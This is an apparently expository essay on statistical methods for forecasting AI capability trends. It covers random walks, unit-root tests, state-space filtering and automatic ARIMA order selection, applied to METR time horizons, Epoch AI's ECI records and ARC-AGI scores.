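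In a full joint model, more attempts and more tasks help to estimate the task difficulties, but the estimates of developer effects and carried-over deviations depend on the number of systems. METR's newer series has only 14, so in a Bayesian model the analyst's prior assumptions would largely determine both the effects and the deviations.

A forecaster with a short series can assume several values of r and report how the interval changes. For the seven systems, an r of 0.5 widens the textbook interval from 111–181 days to roughly 100–235 days. The formula is only approximate for so few points, but this approach shows the uncertainty better than a robust standard error that relies on an estimate of −0.33.

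### A model built for records

Another approach is to model the records directly. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first did this for speedrunning, where players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunning has much longer lists of records than AI does, with 1,731 records in 25 categories. The paper then applies the same approach to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021.

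For benchmarks, their model is

ln(logit(R_t) − logit(R_t+1)) = α + β × ln t + residual

Here R_t is the error rate of the t-th record. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the improvement, so every forecast is an improvement, as the definition of a record requires. Each benchmark has its own α, modeled as a draw from a normal distribution shared by all benchmarks. Data from hundreds of other benchmarks can therefore help estimate α for a benchmark with only three improvements.

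The average α is −1.545 and the average β is −0.573. The typical first improvement is e^(−1.545), or 0.21 on the logit scale, which would lower an error rate of 40% to 35%. The typical tenth improvement is 0.057, which would lower it from 40% to only 38.6%. The 95% range for individual improvements around these values spans a factor of about 54. By the paper's estimate, about one improvement in 50 should be ten times the recent size.

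Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by holding back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's mean L² error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. This is a clear gain, but the comparison is weak because every test case was an improvement by construction. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3%, and there was not enough data to tell which was better.

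The paper also rules out a simple explanation of records, in which every attempt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution and attempts arrive at a constant rate. In both speedrunning and machine learning, the gaps between records stay roughly constant or grow slowly, but under this explanation they would grow much faster. Beating a result in the top 10% would take about ten attempts. The new record would typically be near the top 5%, and beating that would take about 20. In the long run, the waiting time would grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, with each record, so reaching the twentieth would take hundreds of millions of attempts.

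An exponentially growing number of attempts could explain this, but Erdil and Sevilla object that if the rate of attempts and the distribution can both be chosen freely, they can fit any series of records. For AI, a more natural explanation is that the distribution itself improves because developers build on earlier systems. The records would then depend on each other in more ways than each having to beat the last.

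The model is less useful for predicting when a future capability will arrive, because it forecasts the size of the next record and counts records instead of days. Like the first-order autoregression, it therefore treats short and long gaps between systems alike. Erdil and Sevilla added a model of timing for speedruns, which reduced the error of forecasts eight weeks ahead from 3.99% to 3.17%, but they did not do the same for machine learning. They also left sudden changes in speed for later work.

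Their model treats the residuals of different benchmarks as independent, but one new system can set records on many benchmarks at once, so the 254 forecasts provide less evidence than 254 independent tests would. The reported p-value, below one in 100,000, is therefore probably too small, though the gain in accuracy is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Models of METR's horizons and the ECI cannot pool information across series in the same way, because each is a single series with no large collection of similar ones to draw on.

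## Stationarity, differencing and the random-walk alternative

Robust standard errors and block bootstraps keep the fitted line and widen the interval around it. These methods work only if deviations from the line eventually fade. If deviations persist, the series does not return to a fixed line, and the forecaster needs a different model.

Statisticians call a series trend-stationary if its deviations from a fixed trend fade:

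value = a + b × t + fading deviation

They call it difference-stationary, or say that it has a unit root, if only its changes are stationary. The simplest case is a random walk with drift:

value = previous value + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, or average change per step. Suppose a new system scores five ECI points above expectation. This hardly affects the first model's forecast for a system two years later, but it raises every later forecast from the second model by five points.

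Deviations from trend in AI benchmark scores can be temporary or lasting. A lucky measurement affects only one system's score, while a better training method carries over to later systems.

### How forecast errors grow

A forecast from a line can miss because the future value has its own residual, because the line is too high or too low, and because its slope is wrong. For n points with independent residuals of standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast error is

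σ² × (1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S)

where x is the forecast date, x̄ is the average date and S is the sum of squared distances from it. With 21 equally spaced points, S is 770, and a date 8 steps after the last point is 18 steps from the average. The bracket is 1 + 0.05 + 0.42, or 1.47, so the standard error is about 1.2σ.

A random walk accumulates a new shock at every step. If K is the standard deviation of a shock, h steps contribute a variance of h × K². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past changes, which has a variance of K²/m, and any error in the drift grows with each step. The total is

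K² × (h + h²/m)

The 21 points give 20 changes, so for 8 steps the bracket is 8 + 3.2 = 11.2, and the standard error is about 3.3K.

The figures 1.2 and 3.3 have different units because a residual is a distance from the line, while a shock is the unexpected part of one step. If the line is correct, each change includes the new residual minus the old one, so K is 1.41σ and the random walk's 3.3K equals 4.7σ. If the random walk is correct, there is no fixed σ, and the walk's typical distance from its fitted line grows with the number of points, from about 1.2K for 21 points to about 1.7K for 41.

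The next table applies both models to the 13 ECI records that reasoning systems set between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as listed by Epoch AI. The random walk's variance grows with the number of days. The intervals do not account for any error in the scores.

| Forecast date | Line, with 90% interval | Random walk, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 ± 2.4 | 166.0 ± 4.3 |
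| 1 January 2027 | 169.9 ± 2.6 | 170.9 ± 7.1 |
| 9 June 2028 | 190.3 ± 3.8 | 192.2 ± 17.1 |

The central forecasts hardly differ, but after two years the random walk's interval is more than four times as wide as the other model's. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, a score of 167. That is inside both intervals, so it doesn't favour either model. Epoch AI's published interval for its line is 162.0 to 170.8 on that date, wider than the one in the table because it includes uncertainty in the scores.

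### A drift that depends on two points

The average change in a series is its total change divided by the number of steps, because all the values in between cancel out. A random walk therefore takes its drift from the first and last points alone. The ECI record rose from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 12 points a year. A least-squares line through all 19 records of that period rises by 13.9 points a year. (Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest system. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as its successor.)

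The estimated drift depends heavily on the starting point. Starting one record later, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, raises it from about 12 to 16 points a year, because that leaves out the year in which the record barely moved. Measurement error in the first or last score also affects the estimate. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which by itself allows a drift of anywhere from 10.6 to 13.3 points a year.

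Many forecasts implicitly combine the two models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds three years of growth at its rate of 0.55 capability units a year to forecast about 4.4 units in October 2028. It translates this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls the extrapolation naive and warns that the trend may already have changed.

### Fifty-three technologies

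A single short series can't show whether a random walk gives realistic forecast errors. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift and tested the model on many series at once. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly.

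They tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only earlier data. Each forecast used six years of costs, which give five changes, and looked up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. To pool them, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated shock size. With independent shocks, the expected square of this ratio is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

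The first factor arises because the forecaster must also estimate the shock size. It is 2 for five changes and 1.12 for 20.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next change:

change = μ + new shock + θ × previous shock

In this ARIMA(0,1,1) model, a θ (theta) of 0.63 gives neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.45, and it matched the forecast errors well at almost every horizon. With 21 data points and a forecast 8 steps ahead, it raises the standard error from 3.3K to about 4.5K. A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), gives a shortcut for long series and distant forecasts, which is to multiply the variance by (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²), or 1.9 here.

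The value of 0.63 is less certain than its fit to the errors suggests, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match them. When they estimated θ for each technology and averaged the results, they got only about 0.25, a value their tests rejected. Many of the costs are yearly averages, and this alone could produce a θ of about that size, because averaging a random walk over each year gives neighbouring changes a correlation of about 0.25, equivalent to a θ of 0.27.

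Farmer and Lafond also selected the technologies with hindsight. A forecaster in the past would not have known which costs would keep falling, and the 13 excluded series include nuclear power, whose costs rose. However, the errors do include the effects of changes in trend, which they did not model separately. The test therefore gives a better idea of realistic error sizes than a formula fitted to one undisturbed series does.

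Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fixed trend line, especially at short horizons. Lafond and colleagues also used changes rather than levels when they related the costs of 51 products to cumulative production. In levels, the residuals in about half the cases were so strongly autocorrelated that the apparent fit might have been spurious.

AI capability series may behave differently. After adjusting for the length of each gap, neighbouring changes in the 13 ECI records have a correlation of about −0.5. Differencing a straight line with independent residuals produces this correlation, because each residual is added to one change and subtracted from the next. In the ARIMA(0,1,1) model, that case corresponds to a θ of −1. With only 12 changes, the correlation must be beyond about ±0.57 to be distinguishable from zero, so the evidence is suggestive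 at best.

Farmer and Lafond also estimated θ at −1 for five of their 53 technologies and at +1 for three. They treated all eight as likely outliers. Short series often produce such extreme estimates by chance, but some of the five technologies with an estimate of −1 may have followed a straight line.

The link between faster improvement and larger shocks does seem to carry over from the technologies to AI. Among the technologies, the shock size K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in logarithms. The seven METR systems used as an example throughout have a drift of 1.67 a year and shocks of about 1.06, compared with the 1.29 this formula gives. The comparison is rough because METR's horizons improve twice as fast as DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set.

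### Tests for a unit root

Two standard tests try to tell the models apart. The Dickey–Fuller test, from 1979, assumes a unit root and looks for evidence against it. In its version for a series with a trend, the analyst fits

change = a + b × t + γ × previous value + shock

where γ (gamma) equals φ − 1. If γ is zero, a value far above the trend does not make the next change any smaller, so deviations last. If γ is negative, the series tends to return to its trend. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. It doesn't follow the usual t-distribution when there is a unit root, so the 5% critical value for 20 changes is about −3.7 instead of −1.7.

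The KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992, has the opposite null hypothesis, that the series is stationary around a line. The analyst fits the line and keeps a running total of the residuals. The total stays small if deviations from the line fade, because positive and negative residuals soon cancel, but it drifts far from zero if they last. The test statistic is the sum of the squared running totals divided by n² times the variance of the residuals, corrected for autocorrelation. The analyst rejects the null at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 0.146.

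The two tests have opposite null hypotheses, so a failure to reject means something different in each. The table shows results from the simplest form of each test, applied to the ECI records as if they were equally spaced.

| ECI records | Number | Dickey–Fuller (5% critical value) | KPSS (5% critical value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 18 | −1.5 (−3.7) | 0.23 (0.146) |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | −5.8 (−3.9) | 0.09 (0.146) |
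| o1 to Claude Fable 5 | 12 | −2.8 (−3.9) | 0.13 (0.146) |

The tests support a unit root for the full series but a linear trend for reasoning systems alone. Without o1-mini, neither test rejects its null hypothesis, so the data are compatible with both models and the result depends on a single system. The KPSS result for the full series is also fragile, because correcting for correlation between neighbouring observations lowers the statistic to 0.14, just under the critical value.

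Such instability is normal for short series. With 20 values and a φ of 0.8, the Dickey–Fuller test correctly rejects a unit root less than 10% of the time, hardly more often than it wrongly rejects one when the series has it. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for unit-root tests to be effective, and relied on forecast errors instead.

More data would not resolve every case. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that if a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break, standard tests can't reject a unit root even in very large samples. For example, if the slope of a noiseless 21-point series changes at the midpoint, the residuals from a single line form a V, and neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.83. In a test that doesn't allow for the break, this correlation looks like the effect of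 slowly fading or permanent shocks.

Perron built tests that allow for a break and applied them to 14 American macroeconomic series. Earlier tests had failed to reject a unit root for 13 of them. With a break in 1929, he rejected it for 11 of the 14. He concluded that most such series fluctuate around a fixed trend, and that the only shocks with lasting effects were the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price rise.

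His conclusion depends on treating those two events as external to the process. Zivot and Andrews dispute that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. If the analyst picks the break date after looking at the data, the test needs stricter critical values, just as it would if the analyst had searched for a breakpoint.

The ECI raises the same question. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* considers a trend with one slope early in the sample and another later as an alternative to the unit root, and the ECI closely resembles such a trend. If the 2024 change in slope was a single event, the forecaster can fit a line to the later records and use a fairly narrow interval. If it was one of many lasting shocks, others will follow, and the interval must be wide to be realistic. Statistical tests can't determine which it was from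 data with only one such change.

### Unequal gaps between releases

An ordinary autoregression with φ = 0.5 assumes that half of a deviation remains at the next release, no matter how long the gap between releases. Since September 2024, the gaps between ECI records have ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53.

A continuous-time model lets the surviving share depend on the time that has passed:

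deviation now = e^(−κ × gap) × previous deviation + new shock

The constant κ sets how fast deviations fade. The variance of the new shock is σ² × (1 − e^(−2κ × gap)), where σ² is the long-run variance of the deviations. If half of a deviation remains after 53 days, 81% remains after 16 days and 26% after 104. The variance of the new shock is then 34% of σ² for a 16-day gap and 93% for a 104-day gap. As κ approaches zero, with the size of the daily shocks held fixed, the model becomes a random walk whose variance grows in proportion to the number of days.

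This version can't represent a negative correlation between neighbours, since e^(−κ × gap) is always positive. Under it, the estimate of −0.33 for the seven METR systems can only be noise.

Days may not be the right unit either. The ECI record rose by 2.4 points over the 16-day gap but by only 2.0 over the 104-day gap. If progress comes mainly with major releases, measuring time in releases may describe the series better, but the forecaster must then also predict how many releases there will be.

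State-space models handle unequal gaps and measurement error together. They use two equations:

measured score = true level + measurement error

true level = previous true level + drift × gap + lasting shock

An error in the first equation affects only one system's score, while a shock in the second persists in later scores. The Kalman filter predicts the level on each release date and then moves the prediction towards the new score. It makes a larger adjustment when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

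Suppose the filter estimates the level at 161.7 after GPT-5.5 Pro, with a standard error of 1.5. Suppose also that the drift is 14.9 points a year and that lasting shocks have a standard deviation of 3 points over a year. For Claude Fable 5, 47 days later, the filter predicts a level of 163.6, with a standard error of 1.8. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and its published interval implies a standard error of about 2. The filter gives this score a weight of 47% and revises the level to 163.1.

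Published intervals help because they indicate how much of the scatter to expect from measurement. Without them, a series of 13 records contains little information for separating measurement error from lasting shocks. The simple filter assumes that measurement errors are independent, whereas Epoch AI estimates all ECI scores jointly.

### Why differencing doesn't remove a ceiling

Differencing turns a random walk with drift into a stationary series because the changes have a constant mean and variance. Scores with a maximum of 100% can't keep changing this way. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the best score went from 3.0% to 72.9%, then to 84.6%, 92.5% and 95.0%. These gains of 69.9, 11.7, 7.9 and 2.5 percentage points average 23, so a random walk with drift forecasts a next score of 118%.

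As scores approach the ceiling, the variance of their changes shrinks along with the mean. After a system scores 95%, the next can gain at most five points, so large upward shocks are no longer possible. Differencing a second time doesn't help, because the remaining room below the ceiling still limits how much scores can rise.

A unit-root test can also mislead when scores approach a benchmark's maximum. The distance to the ceiling fell from 97 points to 27, 15, 7.5 and 5, much as a stationary autoregression approaches its mean from far below. This pattern shows only that models have few questions left to get right, but an analyst might take it as evidence that shocks to AI progress fade.

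On the logit scale, the steps are about 4.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. Forecasts can't exceed 100%, and the last three steps are much more alike, but the first is still more than five times as large as any other. The forecast for the next score is 99.0% with the first step included and 97.3% without it. The noise isn't constant either. On a test of 120 questions, the step from 92.5% to 95.0% is three more correct answers, and the standard error of the final logit is about as large as that step.

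Several other series are also at or near their maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Later systems can barely raise these scores, however much better they are, so a forecaster who keeps extending the series will see progress appear to stop.

Changes in the test itself cause a different kind of non-stationarity. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, so a change in the record score across that month combines progress with the effect of the correction. The software used to run a system also affects its score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Switching from the first to the second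 would add about 37 points to the series without any change in the system.

Even on a scale without a ceiling, a change of the same size can mean different things at different points. On METR's log scale, steady growth in ability can produce uneven changes because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

The drift also depends on what laboratories train for. A benchmark may improve quickly while developers work on it and slowly once they turn to something else. Differencing removes a constant drift, but not one that changes with developers' priorities.

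A forecaster could let the drift follow a random walk, which amounts to differencing twice. Forecast intervals then become very wide, because each shock to the drift affects every later step. Even if the forecaster knows the current level and drift exactly, the forecast variance after 8 steps is 1² + 2² + … + 8² = 204 times the variance of a single shock, so the standard error is about 14 times the shock's standard deviation.

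## Choosing the order of an autoregressive model by hand and by algorithm

Differencing settles only one of the three numbers in ARIMA(p,d,q). Let w be the series after d rounds of differencing. The full model is

w now = c + φ₁ × (w one step ago) + … + φ_p × (w p steps ago) + shock + θ₁ × (shock one step ago) + … + θ_q × (shock q steps ago)

The p autoregressive terms carry over earlier values, and the q moving-average terms carry over earlier shocks. The two kinds of term differ in how long a shock lasts. In a model with a single autoregressive term and a coefficient of 0.5, the effect of a shock halves at every step, whereas with a single moving-average term and the same coefficient, it halves once and then disappears.

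The constant c looks like a detail, but together with d it determines where a distant forecast goes:

| d | Without a constant | With a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Returns to zero | Returns to the series' mean |
| 1 | Levels off near the last value | Continues along a straight line |
| 2 | Continues along a straight line at roughly the latest pace | Follows a quadratic |

For someone forecasting AI capabilities several years ahead, this table matters more than p and q, which mostly affect the first few steps.

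### The Box–Jenkins procedure

The manual method comes from George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose 1970 book OTexts' *Further reading* calls the classic text on ARIMA models. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Plot the series and look for outliers, plateaus and changes of speed.
2. Transform it so that the noise has a similar size throughout, for example with logarithms for time horizons.
3. Difference it until no trend remains.
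4. Plot the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations of the result, and choose p and q from the pattern.
5. Estimate the coefficients.
6. Check the residuals. If they are still correlated, or a coefficient is close to zero, revise the model and repeat.

The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the coefficient on the kth lag in a regression that also includes all the shorter lags, so it measures what the kth lag adds to them. The textbook chapter *ARIMA models* gives an example in which values two steps apart have a correlation of 0.76 but a partial autocorrelation of only 0.22. Most of the 0.76 arises because each value resembles the one before it.

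Each kind of process has a typical pattern. The examples use coefficients of 0.5 and list the first three lags.

| Process | Autocorrelations | Partial autocorrelations | Example: autocorrelations | Example: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, order p | Fade gradually | Stop after lag p | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 0.50, 0, 0 |
| Moving-average, order q | Stop after lag q | Fade gradually | 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.40, −0.19, 0.09 |
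| Mixed | Fade gradually | Fade gradually | 0.71, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.71, −0.31, 0.15 |

When p and q are both above zero, neither plot cuts off at a particular lag, so the plots don't reveal p or q. *ARIMA models* adds that nobody knows beforehand whether a series is purely autoregressive or purely moving-average, and concludes that picking the best model from these plots rarely works.

The plots are even less useful for short series. If a series has no autocorrelation, its estimated autocorrelations still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so analysts draw a band at ±2/√n and treat anything inside it as possible noise. With 20 points, the band runs from −0.45 to 0.45.

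That hides most real autocorrelation. If the true first autocorrelation is 0.5, the estimate from 20 points, which tends to be too low, falls above the band only about 30% of the time. An analyst also cannot tell the two simple processes in the table apart from 20 points, because they differ mainly at the second lag (0.25 against 0), and distinguishing 0.25 from zero takes more than 64 points. Pure noise can also produce false signals, with at least one estimate in ten lags falling outside the band about 40% of the time.

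For the residual check, the standard tool is the Ljung–Box test, which combines the first m autocorrelations of the residuals (r₁ to r_m) into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + … + r_m² / (n − m)]

If the residuals are independent, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − p − q degrees of freedom, and a large value means the model has missed some dependence. The test has the same weakness as the plots. For a model with no lag terms fitted to 20 observations, a first residual autocorrelation of 0.40 gives a Q of 3.7 for m = 1, just under the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the model passes.

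### The Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes a method for forecasting large numbers of series without an analyst. They implemented it as the R function auto.arima, and later versions keep its structure. For a series without a seasonal pattern, the method has three parts.

To choose the number of differences, d, the program runs a KPSS test on the series at the 5% level. If the test rejects stationarity, the program differences the series and tests again. It stops when a test does not reject stationarity or when d reaches 2.

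With d fixed, the program starts by fitting ARIMA(2,d,2), ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0) and ARIMA(0,d,1). All four include a constant if d is 0 or 1. The program keeps the model with the lowest information criterion.

The program then searches stepwise, trying models that change p, q or both by one, or that add or remove the constant. As soon as one scores better than the current model, the program switches to it and repeats the search, stopping when no such change improves the score. When d is 2, it never includes a constant, because the forecast would then follow a quadratic.

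The 2008 version minimised AIC, but the default is now AICc, according to the function's current source code, *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*. The code also limits p and q to five or a third of the series' length, whichever is smaller, and starts from simpler models if the series has fewer than ten points. It fits ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant as a fifth starting model.

The stepwise search saves time by skipping some candidate models. In the function's documentation, *auto.arima {forecast}*, Hyndman recommends turning it off when analysing just one series and time allows. The full search takes almost no time for a capability series. If p and q add up to at most five, there are 21 combinations of the two, or 42 models if each is fitted with and without a constant.

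### Why AICc cannot choose d

AICc can't be used to choose all three numbers, because its values are comparable only between models of the same data, and differencing changes the data. For a series of 12 scores, ARIMA(1,0,0) assigns a probability density to all 12 levels, while ARIMA(0,1,0) assigns one only to the 11 changes between them, because it includes no assumption about where the series started.

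An analyst could fill the gap by assuming that the first score came from a distribution with an enormous variance V. This adds roughly ln V to the AICc (6.9 if V is a thousand, 13.8 if V is a million), so the arbitrary choice of V would affect the AICc more than any lag. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* reports that even a careful version of this approach tends to difference too often, which harms forecasts and widens their intervals. Hyndman and Khandakar chose the KPSS test because tests that assume a unit root, such as the Dickey–Fuller test, also tend to result in more differencing.

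However, the default test will almost always cause a steadily rising capability series to be differenced. The code by Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild, in *Number of differences required for a stationary series*, tests whether a series is stationary around a fixed level, not around a trend. For up to 18 points it makes no correction for autocorrelation, so a perfectly straight line of n points gives a statistic of (n² + 1)/(10n). This exceeds the 5% critical value of 0.463 from five points onwards.

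The default algorithm therefore never tries the field's basic model, a straight line with deviations that fade. It also can't reach a line with independent residuals through ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = −1, because it rejects any model that close to the invertibility boundary.

A forecaster can avoid this by supplying the date as an explanatory variable, so that the program fits a line first and tests the residuals. But the program still uses 0.463, the critical value for a fixed level, when the correct value for residuals from a fitted line is 0.146. The 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 gave a statistic of 0.23. The program would difference these records by default but not with the date supplied, even though the proper test for a trend rejects stationarity.

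### One METR series, worked both ways

The seven METR systems used throughout can serve as a test case. Both methods need evenly spaced observations, so the series below uses the longest horizon among these systems as of the end of each quarter.

| Quarter | Longest horizon, minutes | ln(horizon) | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.5 | 1.25 | – |
| Q2 and Q3 2023 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
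| Q4 2023 | 3.6 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| Q1 to Q4 2024 | 3.6 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Q1 2025 | 60 | 4.09 | 2.81 |
| Q2 2025 | 121 | 4.80 | 0.70 |
| Q3 2025 | 214 | 5.37 | 0.57 |
| Q4 2025 | 320 | 5.77 | 0.40 |

The flat stretch in 2024 is partly an artifact of using only seven systems, since METR also measured others from that year. An analyst choosing the order by hand can take that into account, but the algorithm receives only the 12 numbers.

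An analyst choosing the order by hand first takes logarithms, because METR's errors are roughly proportional. The plot shows a trend, so the analyst then differences the series. Before differencing, the first three autocorrelations of the log horizons are 0.73, 0.42 and 0.12, and the second partial autocorrelation is only −0.23. These values resemble those of a first-order autoregression, but that model would forecast a fall to about 132 minutes in the next quarter and a slow return to the average of 12 minutes.

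The first four autocorrelations of the 11 changes are 0.11, 0.01, −0.08 and −0.10. All are within the ±0.60 band, so the plots give no reason to include any lags. That leaves ARIMA(0,1,0), the random walk, with or without drift.

The average change, or drift, is 0.41 a quarter, which is a doubling time of 154 days. Its standard error is 0.25, so the t-statistic is 1.6, well short of the 2.2 needed for significance. In *Slides on ARIMA models*, Nau tells analysts to check that all coefficients are significant. An analyst who followed this rule strictly would drop the drift term. Most people who know the field would keep it, because developers are still spending heavily to improve their systems and a record can only rise.

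The Ljung–Box statistic for three lags is 0.26, well below the critical value of 7.8, so the model passes. But one residual, the jump in early 2025, accounts for 82% of the residual sum of squares. The test measures only correlation between residuals, so it can't detect a single huge one. The analyst can see it in a plot and trace it to the missing systems of 2024. The analyst could then reasonably keep the random walk with drift but distrust its estimate of the noise, or abandon the grid and fit a line to the actual release dates.

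The algorithm uses the KPSS test to choose d, the number of times to difference the series. The test statistic is 0.94 for the log horizons, above the critical value of 0.463, so the algorithm differences them. The statistic for the resulting changes is 0.30, below the critical value, so d is 1.

No lag term can pay for itself here. Without a constant, the jump in early 2025 makes up 89% of the sum of squares, and it follows seven quarters with almost no change, so no combination of earlier values predicts it. Lags could remove at most the other 11%, which would lower AICc by 1.3, while the penalty for even one extra parameter is 3.1. With a constant, the first autocorrelation of 0.11 is also far too small to justify a lag. The algorithm thus reaches ARIMA(0,1,0) as well, and only the constant remains to be decided:

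| Criterion | With drift | Without drift |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| BIC | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| AICc | 0.59 | 0.11 |

AICc is less than half a point lower for the model without drift, so the automatic forecast is 320 minutes for every future quarter. AIC, the criterion used in the 2008 version, would have kept the drift. The small-sample correction made AICc the better guide when choosing between a line and a quadratic, but here it produces an implausible forecast because it makes "no growth" the default, and 11 changes are too few to override that default.

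The grid matters just as much. If the forecaster instead interpolates the records at 12 evenly spaced dates from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the long plateau becomes a steady climb. The KPSS statistic for the changes rises to 0.57, so the program differences the series a second time, which rules out a constant. The autocorrelations of the twice-differenced series are all close to zero, which leads to ARIMA(0,2,0). Its forecast repeats the latest gain at every future step.

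| Method | Model | Forecast for early 2026, minutes | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, quarterly records | ARIMA(0,1,0) without drift | 320 | None |
| By hand, quarterly records | ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift | 482 | 154 days |
| Algorithm, interpolated records | ARIMA(0,2,0) | 445 | 188 days |
| By hand, only the quarters of 2025 | ARIMA(0,1,0) with drift | 559 | 113 days |

In the last row, the analyst regards the 2024 plateau as unusable and starts the data with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the four rows involves choosing a lag. The forecasts differ because of the drift, the number of times the series is differenced and how the data are prepared, and only some of these decisions are part of order selection.

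### What the algorithm does not receive

The program takes an ordered list of numbers without release dates, so the forecaster has to build a grid first. The list also omits measurement error, so the program would give the very uncertain horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 the same weight as one METR measured far more precisely.

The procedure also has no term for a break in the trend, so it can only account for one through extra differencing, extra lags or a larger estimate of the noise.

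Ceilings can lead to absurd results. For the five ARC-AGI-2 records in the previous section, which rise from 3.0% to 95.0%, the KPSS statistic is 0.39, so the program would not difference them. AICc then selects a constant mean with no lags, which makes the forecast for the next score 69.6%. If the scores are converted to logits, the statistic is 0.42 and AICc drops the constant too, so the forecast is a logit of zero, or 50%. Five points are far too few for this method, but the code accepts them and even has a special rule for series of three points or fewer.

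Revisions are harder to notice, because the list doesn't show which version of a test produced each score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) set out to forecast AI capability milestones but became an audit of the data. It found that new benchmark versions did not always preserve the old scale, that evaluation protocols changed, and that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. An algorithm will treat a change of scale as a shock to capability, and several results from one source as independent evidence.

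The method is better suited to series of test items, which come at regular intervals and in large numbers. Thomas and colleagues included ARIMA models selected by AICc in their comparison of forecasters. They had 19 systems and ten datasets with usable monthly dates, which makes up to 190 series, too many to choose each model's order carefully by hand.

### Repeatability, outside knowledge and the freedom to choose

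The main advantage of an algorithm is that two people who run the same program on the same data get the same model, while two analysts reading the same plots may choose different ones. IBM's *Guide to ACF PACF plots* warns that plots of real data are never as clean as the examples, and says analysts may treat values inside the band as zero but don't have to, particularly if those values continue a pattern. With 20 data points, almost every value lies inside the band, so this advice leaves the choice largely to the analyst.

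But the repeatability depends on the software and its settings. R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) describes an analyst who fitted automatic ARIMA models to one electricity series with both auto.arima and fable, a newer R package, and was "very surprised by the results". The two programs don't search exactly the same set of models. By default, fable limits the total number of lag terms to six, whereas the stepwise search in auto.arima limits p and q separately.

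The choice of unit-root test can have a larger effect. *Unit root tests and ARIMA models* (2014), a post on Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, discusses a reader's series for which the default settings gave ARIMA(1,0,0). Switching from the KPSS test to a version of the Dickey–Fuller test gave ARIMA(1,2,1). The first model's forecasts return to a fixed mean, while the second's extend a straight line. Reporting only that "auto.arima chose the model" therefore leaves out information that others need to reproduce it.

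An algorithm's choice of order is repeatable but can still be wrong. *Estimating the ARMA orders* simulated 100 series, each with 100 points, from a second-order autoregression with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1. Even with differencing and moving-average terms ruled out in advance, auto.arima selected the correct two lags in only 22 series, one lag in 71 and three in 7. The second coefficient is small, so leaving it out would probably do little harm to forecasts. But most capability series are only a fifth as long as the simulated ones, and there is no reason to believe that a true order exists for them.

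The strongest argument for choosing by hand is that the forecaster can use outside knowledge. In the METR example, that knowledge explained the plateau and justified a drift that the data alone could not establish. But choosing by hand also lets a forecaster keep adjusting the model until the result looks right, and a reader who sees only the final model can't tell how many others the forecaster tried.

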